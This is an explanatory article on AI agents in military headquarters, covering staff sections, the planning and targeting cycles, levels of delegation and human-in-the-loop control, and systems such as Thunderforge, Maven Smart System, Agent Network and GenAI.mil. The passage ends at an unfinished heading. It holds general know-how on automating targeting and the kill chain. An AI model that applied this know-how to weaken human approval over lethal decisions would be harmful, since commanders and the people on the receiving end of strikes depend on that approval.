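# AI agents in military headquarters: planning, staff work and human approval

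## What does a military headquarters do, and which of its tasks could software take over?

A military headquarters consists of a commander and the staff who gather information, prepare plans and write orders for the commander's forces. It decides what ships, squadrons and brigades should do next, in enough detail for them to do it. Since 2024 defence ministries have been buying artificial intelligence (AI) systems for parts of this work, such as drafting plans, assembling lists of targets and reassigning aircraft or supplies. Some systems only produce text, which an officer can use or discard, while others can look up data, change a plan and send the change to units.

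### The operational level

Armed forces usually distinguish three levels of war. At the strategic level, governments decide what a war is for and what they will risk to win it. At the tactical level, units fight. The operational level lies between the two. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) defines it as the level at which commanders plan, conduct and sustain the campaigns and major operations that serve strategic objectives in a theatre (a large region such as the western Pacific).

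One example is a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Benjamin Jensen, who studies military strategy at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used this scenario to test designs for future staffs, as he explains in Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025). Suppose Washington makes the strategic decision to keep food and fuel reaching the island without striking the Chinese mainland. A destroyer captain who hunts a submarine near a convoy is fighting at the tactical level. Between these two levels, a headquarters has to choose which ports to supply first, how many convoys to run each week, which aircraft cover them from which bases, and what to give up elsewhere in the Pacific when missile stocks run low. If it chooses badly, the island could run out of fuel even if the captain wins every engagement.

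### Staff sections and the running estimate

No commander can absorb all the information that such choices need, so the staff divides it by subject. In a US joint headquarters (one that commands forces from several services), each section is labelled with a J and a number. The intelligence section, J2, estimates where the blockading ships and missile batteries are and what the Chinese commander will probably do next. The operations section, J3, runs the current fight, writes the orders for it and checks whether units carry them out. The logistics section, J4, handles fuel, ammunition, spare parts and transport. The plans section, J5, looks further ahead and prepares "branches" (what to do if a typhoon closes the main port) and "sequels" (what to do once the blockade ends).

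Jensen argues in Defense One that Napoleon would recognise this arrangement. Headquarters have kept the same structure but grown as they began to plan for air, space and information as well as land and sea. This growth makes coordination harder, because every pair of sections must keep its work in agreement. Four sections make six pairs, and eight make 28. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* (2025), a CSIS report by Jensen and Matthew Strohmeyer, concludes that the 200-year-old model is too slow for modern war and that smaller staffs with AI should replace it. The Pentagon's AI office funded the report, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which supplies the technology. The model's age is also weak evidence against it, since staffs may have kept the division by subject for two centuries because it works.

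Each section maintains a running estimate, which is its continuously updated judgement of the situation in its own field and of what that situation allows the commander to do. An article on staff design in War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, calls it the basic unit of staff work. For example, a section might take the data that a base holds 60 percent of its jet fuel and judge that the force can escort convoys at the present rate for nine more days, and must then either halve the patrols or bring a tanker ship forward by Thursday. The article also says the US Army found that commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need, because their staffs present the data and skip the analysis.

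Estimates also go out of date at different speeds. An article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, describes staff officers who each work from a different version of a plan because changes don't update automatically across the team. The problem is worse in joint planning, where several organisations circulate the same plan. The article may overstate the problem, since it promotes a mapping tool from the US Army's engineers as the remedy, but it is easy to see how the problem arises. If J4 cuts its fuel figure on Tuesday and J5 is still using Monday's, the new plan may be impossible to carry out even before it is finished.

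### From the commander's intent to a written order

The main US manual for this work is Joint Publication 5-0, *Joint Planning*, whose current edition dates from July 2025. *Joint Campaigning* (2026), the syllabus of an Air Command and Staff College course for mid-career officers, covers the planning process in seven steps. NATO's sequence is nearly the same.

Planning begins when guidance arrives from higher command. The commander studies it and gives the staff initial guidance, which includes the commander's intent. This is a short statement of what the operation is for and what the situation should look like when it ends. It is kept short so that subordinates can act on it even after the detailed plan has failed and nobody can reach headquarters.

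In mission analysis, the staff then works out what the guidance requires. Some tasks are explicit ("escort merchant ships to Taiwan"). Others are implied. If there are mines in the harbour approaches, someone has to clear them, even if no order mentions them. The staff also lists its assumptions, the limits on its freedom of action and the main risks, and condenses the result into a mission statement. The college gives its students 45 minutes and at most 500 words to set out the problem and the mission.

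Next come the courses of action. A course of action is one candidate plan that says which forces do what, where, when and with what support. For the blockade, planners might propose a few large convoys with heavy escort, or a steady stream of small ships into several ports under air cover. Each candidate has to pass five tests:

- Suitable: it would accomplish the mission within the commander's guidance.
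- Feasible: the force has the ships, fuel and time to do it.
- Acceptable: the result is worth the likely losses and risks.
- Distinguishable: it differs in substance from the other candidates.
- Complete: it answers who, what, where, when, how and why.

The staff then wargames the candidate plans, usually in turns of action, reaction and counteraction. One officer moves the convoy, another plays the Chinese commander and sends submarines to meet it, and the first responds. The staff does this to find where a plan fails and where the commander will have to choose between alternatives.

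After that, the staff compares the remaining candidates against criteria the commander has approved. Suppose the large convoys score 8 for tonnage delivered and 4 for safety, while the small ships score 5 and 8. With equal weights, the small ships win 13 to 12. If tonnage counts double, the large convoys win 20 to 18. Any spreadsheet can do this sum, but the result depends on the weights and on the judgment of whoever gave the convoys a 4 for safety.

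The commander approves one course of action, often with changes, and the staff turns it into a plan or an order. US orders traditionally have five paragraphs, which cover the situation, the mission, how units will carry it out, how they will be supplied, and who commands whom and how they will communicate.

Planning is less orderly in practice than on paper. NATO treats it as continuous, with staffs still revising after they issue the order, and the college teaches that the first two steps overlap and repeat. Commanders can also depart from the sequence. Since 2019 the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library* has described joint doctrine as official advice, with the commander's judgement paramount. This probably matters for software, because a tool that assumes seven steps in a fixed order will fit badly in a headquarters where the commander picks a course of action halfway through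 the wargame.

### Choosing targets

Targeting is a cycle within the campaign, and US doctrine divides it into six phases. In the first, which a student guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff describes at length, the commander states the end state and objectives. Analysts then develop and prioritize possible targets, and planners work out which weapons or other means could produce the desired effect. The commander decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out their missions, and the staff assesses the results, which shape the next cycle. The intelligence, operations and plans sections all take part, using guidance from the commander and target proposals from subordinate commands. The US Air Force's *Targeting* also describes a dynamic process for targets that staffs identify too late for this deliberate one, such as a missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel. Targets for aircraft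 go into the air tasking order, the daily order that assigns aircraft, weapons, targets and times.

### Which tasks suit software?

Software could easily take over collecting data and assembling briefing slides. According to the War on the Rocks article on staff design, these tasks take up a large share of staff hours but require little judgement. Intelligence synthesis and the development of courses of action are harder, according to the same article, because both require interpretation. But both also involve a lot of comparing and updating, which machines do well. On this view, the commander still decides how much risk to take and what a result is worth.

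Jensen expects agents to do much of the planning work. In Defense One he describes software that reads doctrine manuals, drafts plans, plays the enemy and varies the assumptions to produce more options, while officers spend the time they save on "what if" questions. He bases this partly on his experiments at Marine Corps University, where even basic language models (AI models that generate text) sped up staff estimates. Another article in War on the Rocks, which argues for adopting such systems quickly, predicts that within a few years AI agents will represent planners, logisticians, intelligence officers and operators. That forecast comes from advocates, and faster estimates in an experiment don't show that software can replace the officers responsible for them.

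The five tests for a course of action roughly show which planning tasks software could take over. Feasibility is largely arithmetic about range, fuel and numbers of escorts, which software can do if the figures are right. Software can also check whether a plan is complete and whether two plans differ in substance. Suitability is harder to judge because it depends on how one interprets the commander's guidance. Acceptability depends on how many ships the commander is prepared to lose, which software can't look up in a database. A system can draft an answer, but someone then has to adopt it as their own.

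### Chatbots, decision-support systems and agents

The term "AI" covers at least three kinds of staff software. One is the chatbot, which answers a request with text. An officer might paste in 20 pages of logistics reports and ask for a summary, and nothing more happens unless the officer acts on it. ChatGPT Mil, which the Pentagon added to its GenAI.mil platform in August 2026 for document-heavy planning and logistics work, offers this kind of help.

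A decision-support system gives information or recommendations to a person who decides. It usually draws on live military data, and it need not contain a language model. For example, a program that uses ship positions and fuel levels to rank six possible convoy routes is a decision-support system, even if it relies on ordinary optimisation methods from the 1990s.

An AI agent is software built around an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools, querying data or directing other software. An agent told to find a replacement for a broken-down tanker aircraft might query the maintenance database for available tankers, calculate which of them can reach the patrol area in time, find that the best one already has a job, look for a way to cover that job, and write up the change. Nobody has to specify these steps beforehand. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* describes this ability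 to plan, test and execute actions in many steps as the break with earlier AI. Scale AI has a commercial interest in calling it a break, but the technical distinction is real.

The categories overlap, and a product's name is not a reliable way to tell which one it belongs to. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon's Agent Network, which dates from June 2026, continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and turns what it finds into options for commanders, while people select the targets. Such a system may well work as an agent internally, but the commander who reads the options uses it as a decision-support system.

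### Four levels of delegation

It is more useful, then, to ask what a headquarters allows the software to do in a given task. Four levels cover most cases.

| What the software does | Staff example | What an officer still does |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | Writes a situation report on the last 12 hours of convoy movements | Checks, corrects and issues the report |
| Recommends | Ranks missile batteries as possible targets | Chooses from the list, reorders it or rejects it |
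| Acts after approval | Moves a tanker aircraft to another patrol | Approves the change before the software sends it |
| Acts under supervision | Turns a surveillance drone towards an unidentified ship | Watches and can reverse the change, without approving each one |

The biggest technical step is from software that recommends to software that acts once an officer approves. If software only drafts or recommends, nothing changes when an officer ignores its output. Software that acts needs permission to write to the system of record, the database or application whose entries count as the official state of a plan, target or order. With that permission, a careless click on "approve" can send a tanker crew to the wrong place, because there is no second officer retyping the order who might have noticed the mistake.

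Each level applies to a task, so one agent can work at several levels, drafting reports, recommending routes and retasking drones. The levels don't measure danger. If software sends a drone the wrong way without approval, the headquarters may lose an hour of surveillance. A ranked target list is formally only a recommendation, but if an officer accepts it without reading it, people may be wrongly killed. Ranking also influences decisions more than the word "recommends" suggests, because an officer who sees the top 20 of 400 candidates will rarely look at the rest.

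### In the loop and on the loop

Military writers often describe human control with two phrases that are older than today's agents. A human is "in the loop" if the process stops until a person consents, and "on the loop" if it continues while a person watches and can step in. If the person does nothing, the tanker stays where it is because the software acts only after approval, but the drone turns anyway because the software acts under supervision. Drafting and recommending are also commonly called "in the loop", although there the person does more than consent, since nothing leaves the headquarters until an officer sends it.

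Writers don't always use the phrases this carefully. Jensen writes in Defense One that agents promise to automate even "limited decision cycles" and also that a human remains in the loop. Both can be true if the human gives approval at the end of each cycle. If the human gives approval only at the start, most people would call that "on the loop." The phrases also don't describe how well the person checks. The War on the Rocks article on staff design cites researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, who documented how little protection a human in the loop provides when the screen's design pushes users to defer to the machine.

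In real systems, it can be even harder to tell whether a person is in the loop or on it. Suppose the software will move the tanker in ten minutes unless an officer objects. The screen may show an "approve" button and the officer's name, but the change goes through if the officer does nothing, so the officer is on the loop. Or suppose a commander approves a rule in the morning that lets the software retask any drone within 50 kilometres of a convoy. The commander was in the loop for the rule, but by the afternoon the staff is on the loop for each of the 30 changes the software makes under it.

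## What have defence ministries bought, and what are the systems contracted to do?

Most of the systems that defence ministries have bought for their headquarters since 2024 are meant to draft text or make recommendations, and few are meant to take action themselves. Two American companies hold many of the big contracts. Palantir, which makes software for combining and analysing data, supplies the Maven Smart System to US and NATO headquarters and has sold it to Poland. Scale AI leads Thunderforge, a prototype for planning campaigns. Public information about these systems comes mostly from contract notices, press releases and officials' remarks, which show fairly well what each ministry wants. There is much less evidence of how the software performs in a working headquarters.

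### Thunderforge

Thunderforge is the most direct attempt to buy help with campaign planning. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial firms, gave Scale AI a prototype contract for the system, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners. The Pentagon did not disclose the price, according to Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia*. The first users are US Indo-Pacific Command, which would run a war over Taiwan, and US European Command. The system is supposed to help them develop campaigns, allocate resources across a theatre and make strategic assessments.

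Those are broad phrases. The list of wanted functions in DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* is more exact. The military asked for software that could:

- take in and summarise large volumes of planning information
- find patterns and relationships in it
- draft operations plans, concept plans (shorter plans without the full detail) and operations orders
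- wargame courses of action automatically and compare their advantages, disadvantages and risks

The listed tasks cover most of the planning process, from mission analysis to the written order, but not the commander's choice between courses of action.

Anduril supplies Lattice, a system for sharing data, while Microsoft and Scale AI supply language models. Based on earlier military experiments, Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* predicts that the models will pull key details out of written reports and write drafts for staff officers to review. The article also reports that planners now spend hundreds of hours collecting bridge capacities, port capacities, readiness reports and ammunition stocks from old computer systems that don't work together. Much of any time saved may therefore come from putting the data in one place, which doesn't require a language model.

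Indo-Pacific Command planned to try Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which its headquarters and subordinate commands fight a simulated enemy. Success in the exercise helps the subordinate commands earn certification as ready for combat. The command ran the first half in April 2025 with other AI tools. In Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025), Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, said the second half would add Thunderforge, which would use modelling and simulation to assess courses of action. He wanted the software to later help staff follow the fight as it happened. He was speaking the week before the second half began, so his account contains no results.

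The headquarters was already using a language model before the Thunderforge contract. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads the command, called it "an AI-enabled headquarters" for that reason in February 2025, a month before the contract. Finding out what Thunderforge adds would require comparing a staff that uses it with one that already has a language model, as well as with one that has none.

The only public figure for Thunderforge's performance comes from its supplier, Scale AI. In an advertisement titled *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, the company claims to cut "strategic and operational planning time" by 36 percent and offers readers results from Thunderforge at the two commands. On its web page *Scale for National Security & Homeland Defense*, the same 36 percent appears next to the words "mission and mission analysis". Mission analysis is only one step of planning,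 so if it takes a fifth of the total time, making it 36 percent faster would shorten planning by only about 7 percent. Scale AI doesn't state alongside either figure which task it timed or what baseline it used, so the number is best treated as advertising until the company or a command publishes the test.

The Pentagon has nonetheless kept buying from Scale AI. In May 2026 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave the company a $500 million contract for data analysis and decision support, up from $100 million in September 2025, according to a Bloomberg story cited in *Pentagon awards $500M contract to Meta-backed Scale AI* (Gokmen, 2026). The $500 million is a ceiling, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, so the Pentagon may spend less. The award is decent evidence that officials want more of what Scale AI sells, but it is weak evidence that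 Thunderforge passed its trial, because the contract is broader than Thunderforge and comes from a different office. The Defense Innovation Unit planned to extend the prototype to other combatant commands (the US headquarters that each run a region or a function such as transport) if it met expectations, and Scale AI's advertisement still names only the original two.

### The Maven Smart System

Maven is much further along. It began in 2017 as Project Maven, which aimed to have software find vehicles, buildings and people in drone footage, because analysts watching a screen for 16 hours get tired and miss things. The Maven Smart System grew out of it and now combines many kinds of data on one map.

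DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a March 2026 demonstration of the Maven Smart System by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. An officer using the system looks at one screen, which replaces eight or nine separate systems, and turns layers of data on and off. A few clicks on an object turn it into a "detection", which then moves into a workflow. The software proposes ways to attack the object and helps to identify the best aircraft or weapon. The officer selects an option and can move directly to carrying it out in the same program.

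Stanley calls these proposals courses of action, but they are much smaller than the ones a plans section writes. In the demonstration, a course of action is a way to hit one target. A system that proposes these well may not be able to plan how to break a blockade, which involves convoys, bases and reserves. One former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the video was an "extended Palantir commercial" that left out much of what the platform does and gave viewers the false idea that AI was running the war in the Middle East.

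In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year, $480 million contract with Palantir to bring Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). These were the commands for the Middle East, Europe, the Indo-Pacific, North America and military transport. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 because it expected more demand. By March 2026 every combatant command was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). US forces also used it to prepare targets in the war with Iran.

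On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by the end of September. A program of record has its own line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year spending plan, which makes it about as permanent as a Pentagon program can be. Feinberg also wanted the change to bring rigorous testing standards and clear responsibility for performance. Emelia Probasco, a former naval officer at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), thinks the new status will push the services to organise training and maintenance, which had apparently lagged behind as the program spread to the whole force. But she also argues, in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), that Maven grew quickly because it had so little structure, and she worries that the new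 status could stifle it.

Until September 2026 the Marine Corps' Maven licence covered only certain commands, and only on the military's secret-level network. Since 1 October, personnel at any echelon, including reservists, can get accounts on any network they have permission to use, according to Terrill, who writes for Military Times. About 5,500 Marines used Maven in one month in the summer of 2026. The service has not published the cost of the new licence. The Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. This change may matter more than the number of accounts, because once units report their position and strength through Maven, other headquarters will probably treat it as the system of record for that information, even without a formal decision to do so.

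Maven began as an intelligence tool and now also serves the operations and logistics sections of a joint staff. According to ExecutiveGov, Stanley told a conference in September 2026 that the Pentagon was finding uses for it in logistics, supply chains, readiness and budgets, and that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. He also said the war with Iran had shown the need for a better view of munitions stocks. Sharing Maven could make sections less likely to work from different figures, but one wrong figure in it would reach all of them at once.

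### The January 2026 AI strategy

Feinberg's order followed a wider strategy. On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon (also called the Department of War) issued a memorandum directing the whole department to become "AI-first". The strategy relies mainly on seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with one accountable leader who reports progress every month. The important ones for headquarters work are Agent Network, which develops agents for battle management and decision support, and GenAI.mil, which gives staff access to commercial language models. Enterprise Agents is meant to produce a playbook for building agents that do office work, and another project is meant to speed up simulation.

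Several of the memorandum's rules affect what a headquarters receives and how well anyone has tested it. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's guide for contractors, sets them out:

- Suppliers should be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion.
- A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that are not in statute, including some for testing and for the authority to operate (the formal security approval that software needs before it may run on a military network).
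- An office that refuses to release data to a cleared user with a valid purpose has seven days to justify the refusal.
- New AI contracts must allow "any lawful use" of the software.
- Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding.

Every project also has to report how fast it deploys and how long its operational cycles take. Both measure speed, so a headquarters could do well on them while its plans got no better, or got worse. Under the 30-day rule, a command that tests a planning tool in March may also be using a different model by June. The test would still be useful because the data connections and screens might stay the same, but its results would no longer apply to the model that writes the draft or ranks the options.

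Maven has already gone through such a change, although for a different reason. The Pentagon relied on Anthropic's models for classified work. Anthropic wanted its contract to prohibit mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on being allowed all lawful uses. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered its removal. In August 2026 a federal district judge ruled that this designation was "illegal and baseless", while a separate case was still before an appeals court in September. By then all of the Maven work had moved to other companies' models, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael admitted that depending on one model had been a mistake. He also claimed that Maven users liked newer versions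 of ChatGPT better and found xAI's Grok much faster. He was defending a decision he had supported, and users' preferences don't show whether a model's recommendations are more accurate.

The Pentagon has since widened its choice of suppliers. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* reports that in May 2026 it reached agreements with eight firms, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and SpaceX, to put AI on classified networks. These deals provide models and computing power, but they don't by themselves give a planning staff a tool with access to its doctrine or fuel figures.

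### Agent Network

The Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026 with its combatant commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. Palantir provides the underlying command-and-control software. The other named supplier is Lumbra, a newer company run by military and intelligence veterans. It makes orchestration software, which coordinates several AI agents. The announcement gives no contract value.

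The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that are meant to give commanders options "within seconds", while people still choose the targets. The project's mandate is broader, covering everything from campaign planning to execution of the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it), according to the Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office's website. Giving commanders options is a form of recommendation, whereas execution involves sending instructions to units, which would put some agents at a higher level of delegation. The launch announcement does not show that the network does this yet.

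The announcement is also vague about testing. The Pentagon promises rigorous testing and oversight "throughout development and fielding", which could mean that most of the evaluation had yet to happen when commanders got access. The announcement includes no results from any of the three commands.

Outside experts disagree about how much such agents can do. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites an argument by Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, that a language model's answers can't be reliable on problems that need more operations than it can perform. A model performs a limited number of operations for each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes, however hard the question is. The argument is strongest for a model that works alone, because an agent can hand a difficult routing problem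 to an ordinary optimisation program. But the agent still has to set the problem up correctly, and an officer who sees only the finished option may not know whether the program calculated it or the language model produced it alone.

Illia Pashkov, who runs an AI company and edits a publication about agents, told Defense One that he had watched agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. That may well be true, but he works in the industry. He also worries about a confident agent that runs without a log or a responsible human. A Pentagon intelligence security official expected it to be nearly impossible to govern every agent the department builds. That official did not work on Agent Network, so the remark is about the general rush to build agents rather than a fault in this system.

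### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil has by far the largest number of potential users. The Pentagon announced it in December 2025 for more than 3 million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors, starting with Google's Gemini and adding ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. That excludes most details of a real war plan. A logistics officer could use the platform to condense a long unclassified maintenance policy to two pages, but not to work on a secret convoy schedule.

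Three million people have access to GenAI.mil, but the number who use it may be smaller, and users' opinions of it vary. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring a document into the office unless they have run it through AI at least once. Another complained that work which takes 20 minutes with a commercial model at home takes four hours on government systems, because the official cannot build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an inbox. That restriction evidently didn't apply to everyone, since the Pentagon had been training sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents that July. For most staff work, GenAI.mil is still used to produce text.

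### NATO and the European buyers

NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025, after a procurement of only six months. The alliance's communications and information agency (NCIA) announced the purchase in *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The main user is Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations from Mons, Belgium. It expected to start using the system within 30 days, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). Janes, a defence information company, quotes a NATO statement that lists intelligence fusion, targeting, planning and faster decisions among the system's purposes.

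The price is uncertain. The Vanguard USA's *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026) cites one news outlet that reports neither side has disclosed it and another that puts it at 480 million euros. That figure may be a mix-up with the first US Maven contract, which was for 480 million dollars.

The system reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, and four days later the agency confirmed in a letter that it met all of the command's requirements. NATO also approved it for the alliance's classified network. Thunderforge has no comparable public milestones. These steps certify that the software works as specified and is secure enough to run, not whether it helps a staff write better plans. Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) describes a modest use. In the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026,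 the centre, which trains NATO headquarters, used Maven to automate the scripting of the exercise and the responses of the opposing force. That saves work for the people who run exercises and may make the enemy more demanding, but the officers in training still have to do the planning. NATO now intends to extend the system to all headquarters below Allied Command Operations.

Poland, the newest customer, signed a contract for Maven in November 2026, according to Adamowski (2026), *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*. The contract is worth about $300 million over five years, according to Fakti.bg's *Poland signs $300 million deal with Palantir*. Maven is to combine data, build a common picture and offer commanders possible courses of action, while authorised officers still make the decisions. Its uses include targeting and logistics, according to Defence24's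 *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence. MoD signs an agreement with Palantir*. The defence ministry ran tests and exercises with Palantir's engineers before it signed, but at the end of 2026 Poland had not yet shown what its headquarters could do with the system.

The Polish contract also addresses the fear of a sudden shutdown, which has deterred other countries. The ministry insists that the encryption keys, servers and data will stay with the Polish armed forces and that Palantir will have no remote access. Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir's business in Britain and Europe, told Reuters in October 2026 that neither the company nor the US government could switch Maven off, as TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia* reports. These assurances don't settle what would happen after a year without updates, when the software would still run but might no longer work well with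 newer sensors and models.

Germany and France have not adopted Maven for their own forces. Thomas Daum, the German vice admiral in charge of cyber operations, ruled it out in April 2026 because he did not want a private company's employees having access to national military data. France has developed its own service, Arcadia, and the two countries have agreed to explore building defence software. The Dutch army wants a European alternative by 2028, and Poland is developing two systems, AIRON and NEFRYT, that could eventually replace Palantir's.

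In September 2025, Britain announced a partnership with Palantir that includes work on military planning and targeting. The British Army has also tried out Project Asgard, which connects sensors, decision software and weapons so that units can find and strike targets faster. Asgard is mostly about tactical strikes, so a successful trial would provide little evidence about software that plans a campaign.

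### China

The public evidence on China is weaker still. A report by Strider Technologies and the Special Competitive Studies Project, two American organisations that follow technological competition with China, found that Chinese AI companies were developing tools for decision-making and combat simulation, and that some had won contracts from the Chinese military. The report, quoted in Defense One, treats these contracts as a sign that the military is bringing more capable AI into its systems. Chinese military writers have for years discussed "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI would help commanders understand a battle and choose what to do.

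Such writing shows what its authors want, and a tender shows that some unit wanted to buy something, but neither is evidence that a system is in use. A tender for a "command decision aid" could lead to no contract, a prototype at a military university, or software that every theatre headquarters uses, and the document would look the same in each case. Even a signed contract wouldn't show whether officers trust the product. The same is true of American purchases, though reporters can at least ask US commands how many people log in. It is reasonable to conclude that the Chinese military is looking for AI to support commanders' decisions, but how far it has got is unknown.

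### What the stated functions amount to

The US version of Maven is the hardest system to place on the four levels of delegation. In Stanley's demonstration, an officer picks an option and moves straight to carrying it out. If that step sends an instruction to a unit, the software acts after approval, but if it only prepares a request that another officer checks and sends, the software recommends. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop said that a platform that shares information and a platform for command and control are "two fundamentally different things", and that the new status as a program of record could move Maven from one to the other. The table therefore gives both levels for US Maven. For the other systems, it follows what buyers and suppliers have announced, which may differ from what a particular headquarters allows.

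| System | Stated function | Level of delegation | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thunderforge | Drafts plans and orders, wargames and compares courses of action | Drafts and recommends | Prototype for two US commands |
| Maven Smart System (US) | Combines data, detects targets, proposes weapons and starts the chosen action | Recommends, and possibly acts after approval | In use at every combatant command |
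| Agent Network | Scans data and presents options to commanders | Recommends | Launched with three US commands, no public results |
| GenAI.mil | Summarises and writes unclassified documents | Drafts | Open to over 3 million people |
| Maven (NATO) | Supports intelligence, targeting and planning | Recommends | Approved for classified use, spreading to more headquarters |
| Maven (Poland) | Builds a common picture and offers courses of action | Recommends | Contract signed |
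| Chinese decision aids | Support decisions and simulate combat | Recommend, if fielded | Some contracts reported, fielding unconfirmed |

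## How does an AI agent turn a commander's intent into a plan?

An AI planning agent goes through much the same stages as a human staff. It reads the order, collects facts about forces and terrain, drafts several courses of action, tests them and presents the ones that pass. A language model can handle the reading and writing, but the arithmetic needs deterministic software, which always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Suppliers publish little about how the systems they have sold to ministries work, so most of what outsiders know about the mechanism comes from research papers.

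### The parts of a planning agent

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) outlines a generic design. An orchestrator, or control program, repeatedly calls a language model, breaks the job into smaller tasks and assigns them to other agents. It also has a memory and can use databases, simulators and other programs as tools. In the paper's campaign-planning example, one agent models what supplies the force needs, another models strike options and a third works out what intelligence to collect. The orchestrator then combines their results into courses of action.

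*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a design for Brazil's armed forces, limits each specialised agent to some of the data and tools and requires approval for any recommendation that could affect operations. An agent that recommends a supply route, for example, would query maps, weather forecasts and reports of dangerous areas, then list the advantages and risks of each route, along with the sources it used.

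*Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (2025) argues that a single model has trouble staying consistent or going back over earlier choices because it writes its answer from start to finish. Splitting the plan among specialised agents gives each one a shorter task and less to keep track of. But agents often pass results to each other as ordinary prose, and a number or a condition can be lost on the way.

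### A worked case: rerouting aircraft after a base closes

In an invented case, a missile attack closes an air base at 10:00 while eight of its fighters are in the air. The commander orders the staff to land them safely and to keep four fighters over a convoy from 14:00 to 16:00.

The agent first turns the order into a list of tasks, times and limits. A language model suits this step because orders are written in ordinary prose and officers word them differently. A mistake in the list affects every later step, so an officer should confirm the list before the agent continues.

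Next the agent collects the facts. The language model can write the database queries, but the figures should come directly from the database, because a figure the model recalls from training, such as a fuel capacity, may be wrong. The data also have to be in a form the software can use. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, the company that made the best tool first standardised all the data and spreadsheets in a briefing of about 20 pages and translated the written parts for its software.

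In this case each fighter has 2,400 kg of fuel left, burns 3 kg per kilometre and must land with 600 kg in reserve. Three other bases are open:

| Base | Distance from the fighters | Free parking spaces | Missiles in store |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 300 km | 4 | Yes |
| East | 450 km | 8 | No |
| South | 700 km | 12 | Yes |

The fuel is enough for (2,400 − 600) ÷ 3 = 600 km, so South is out of reach. North has room for only four fighters. A few lines of ordinary code can check both limits, so there is no reason to use a language model for the arithmetic.

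The model then drafts two courses of action. One sends all eight fighters to East. The other sends four to North and four to East. The four at North refuel, load new missiles and leave to guard the convoy for the first hour, and the four at East guard it for the second. Drafting suits a language model because there are many ways to combine bases, groups and times. However, Richard and colleagues point out that two staffs can give such a system the same problem and get different plans without either making a mistake.

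A timing program now checks the split plan. At 900 km/h, the first group reaches North at 10:20. It needs three hours to refuel and rearm and another hour to fly to the convoy, so it arrives at 14:20 and leaves the ships uncovered for 20 minutes. The program reports this gap to the model, which swaps the groups so that East goes first. The fighters at East only have to refuel, which takes 90 minutes, and they are also an hour from the convoy, so they can easily arrive by 14:00. The North group relieves them at 15:00. With full tanks of 9,000 kg, the fighters in each group can fly for about three hours, enough to reach the convoy, patrol for an hour and return.

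The revised plan passes, but East has no missiles, so the first patrol has only the two that each fighter still carries. If all eight fighters land at East, both patrols have this problem. A simulation could estimate how often each plan would fail against an air attack. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026) describes Scale AI's larger ambitions for Thunderforge, whose agents would run thousands of simulations overnight. The model then writes up the two options, and the commander decides whether two missiles per fighter are enough.

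For a problem this small, a conventional solver (a program that searches for a combination that satisfies a list of constraints) could have found the swap by itself. A language model is more useful when the constraints are written in orders and reports that nobody has turned into tables.

### Does dividing the work produce better plans?

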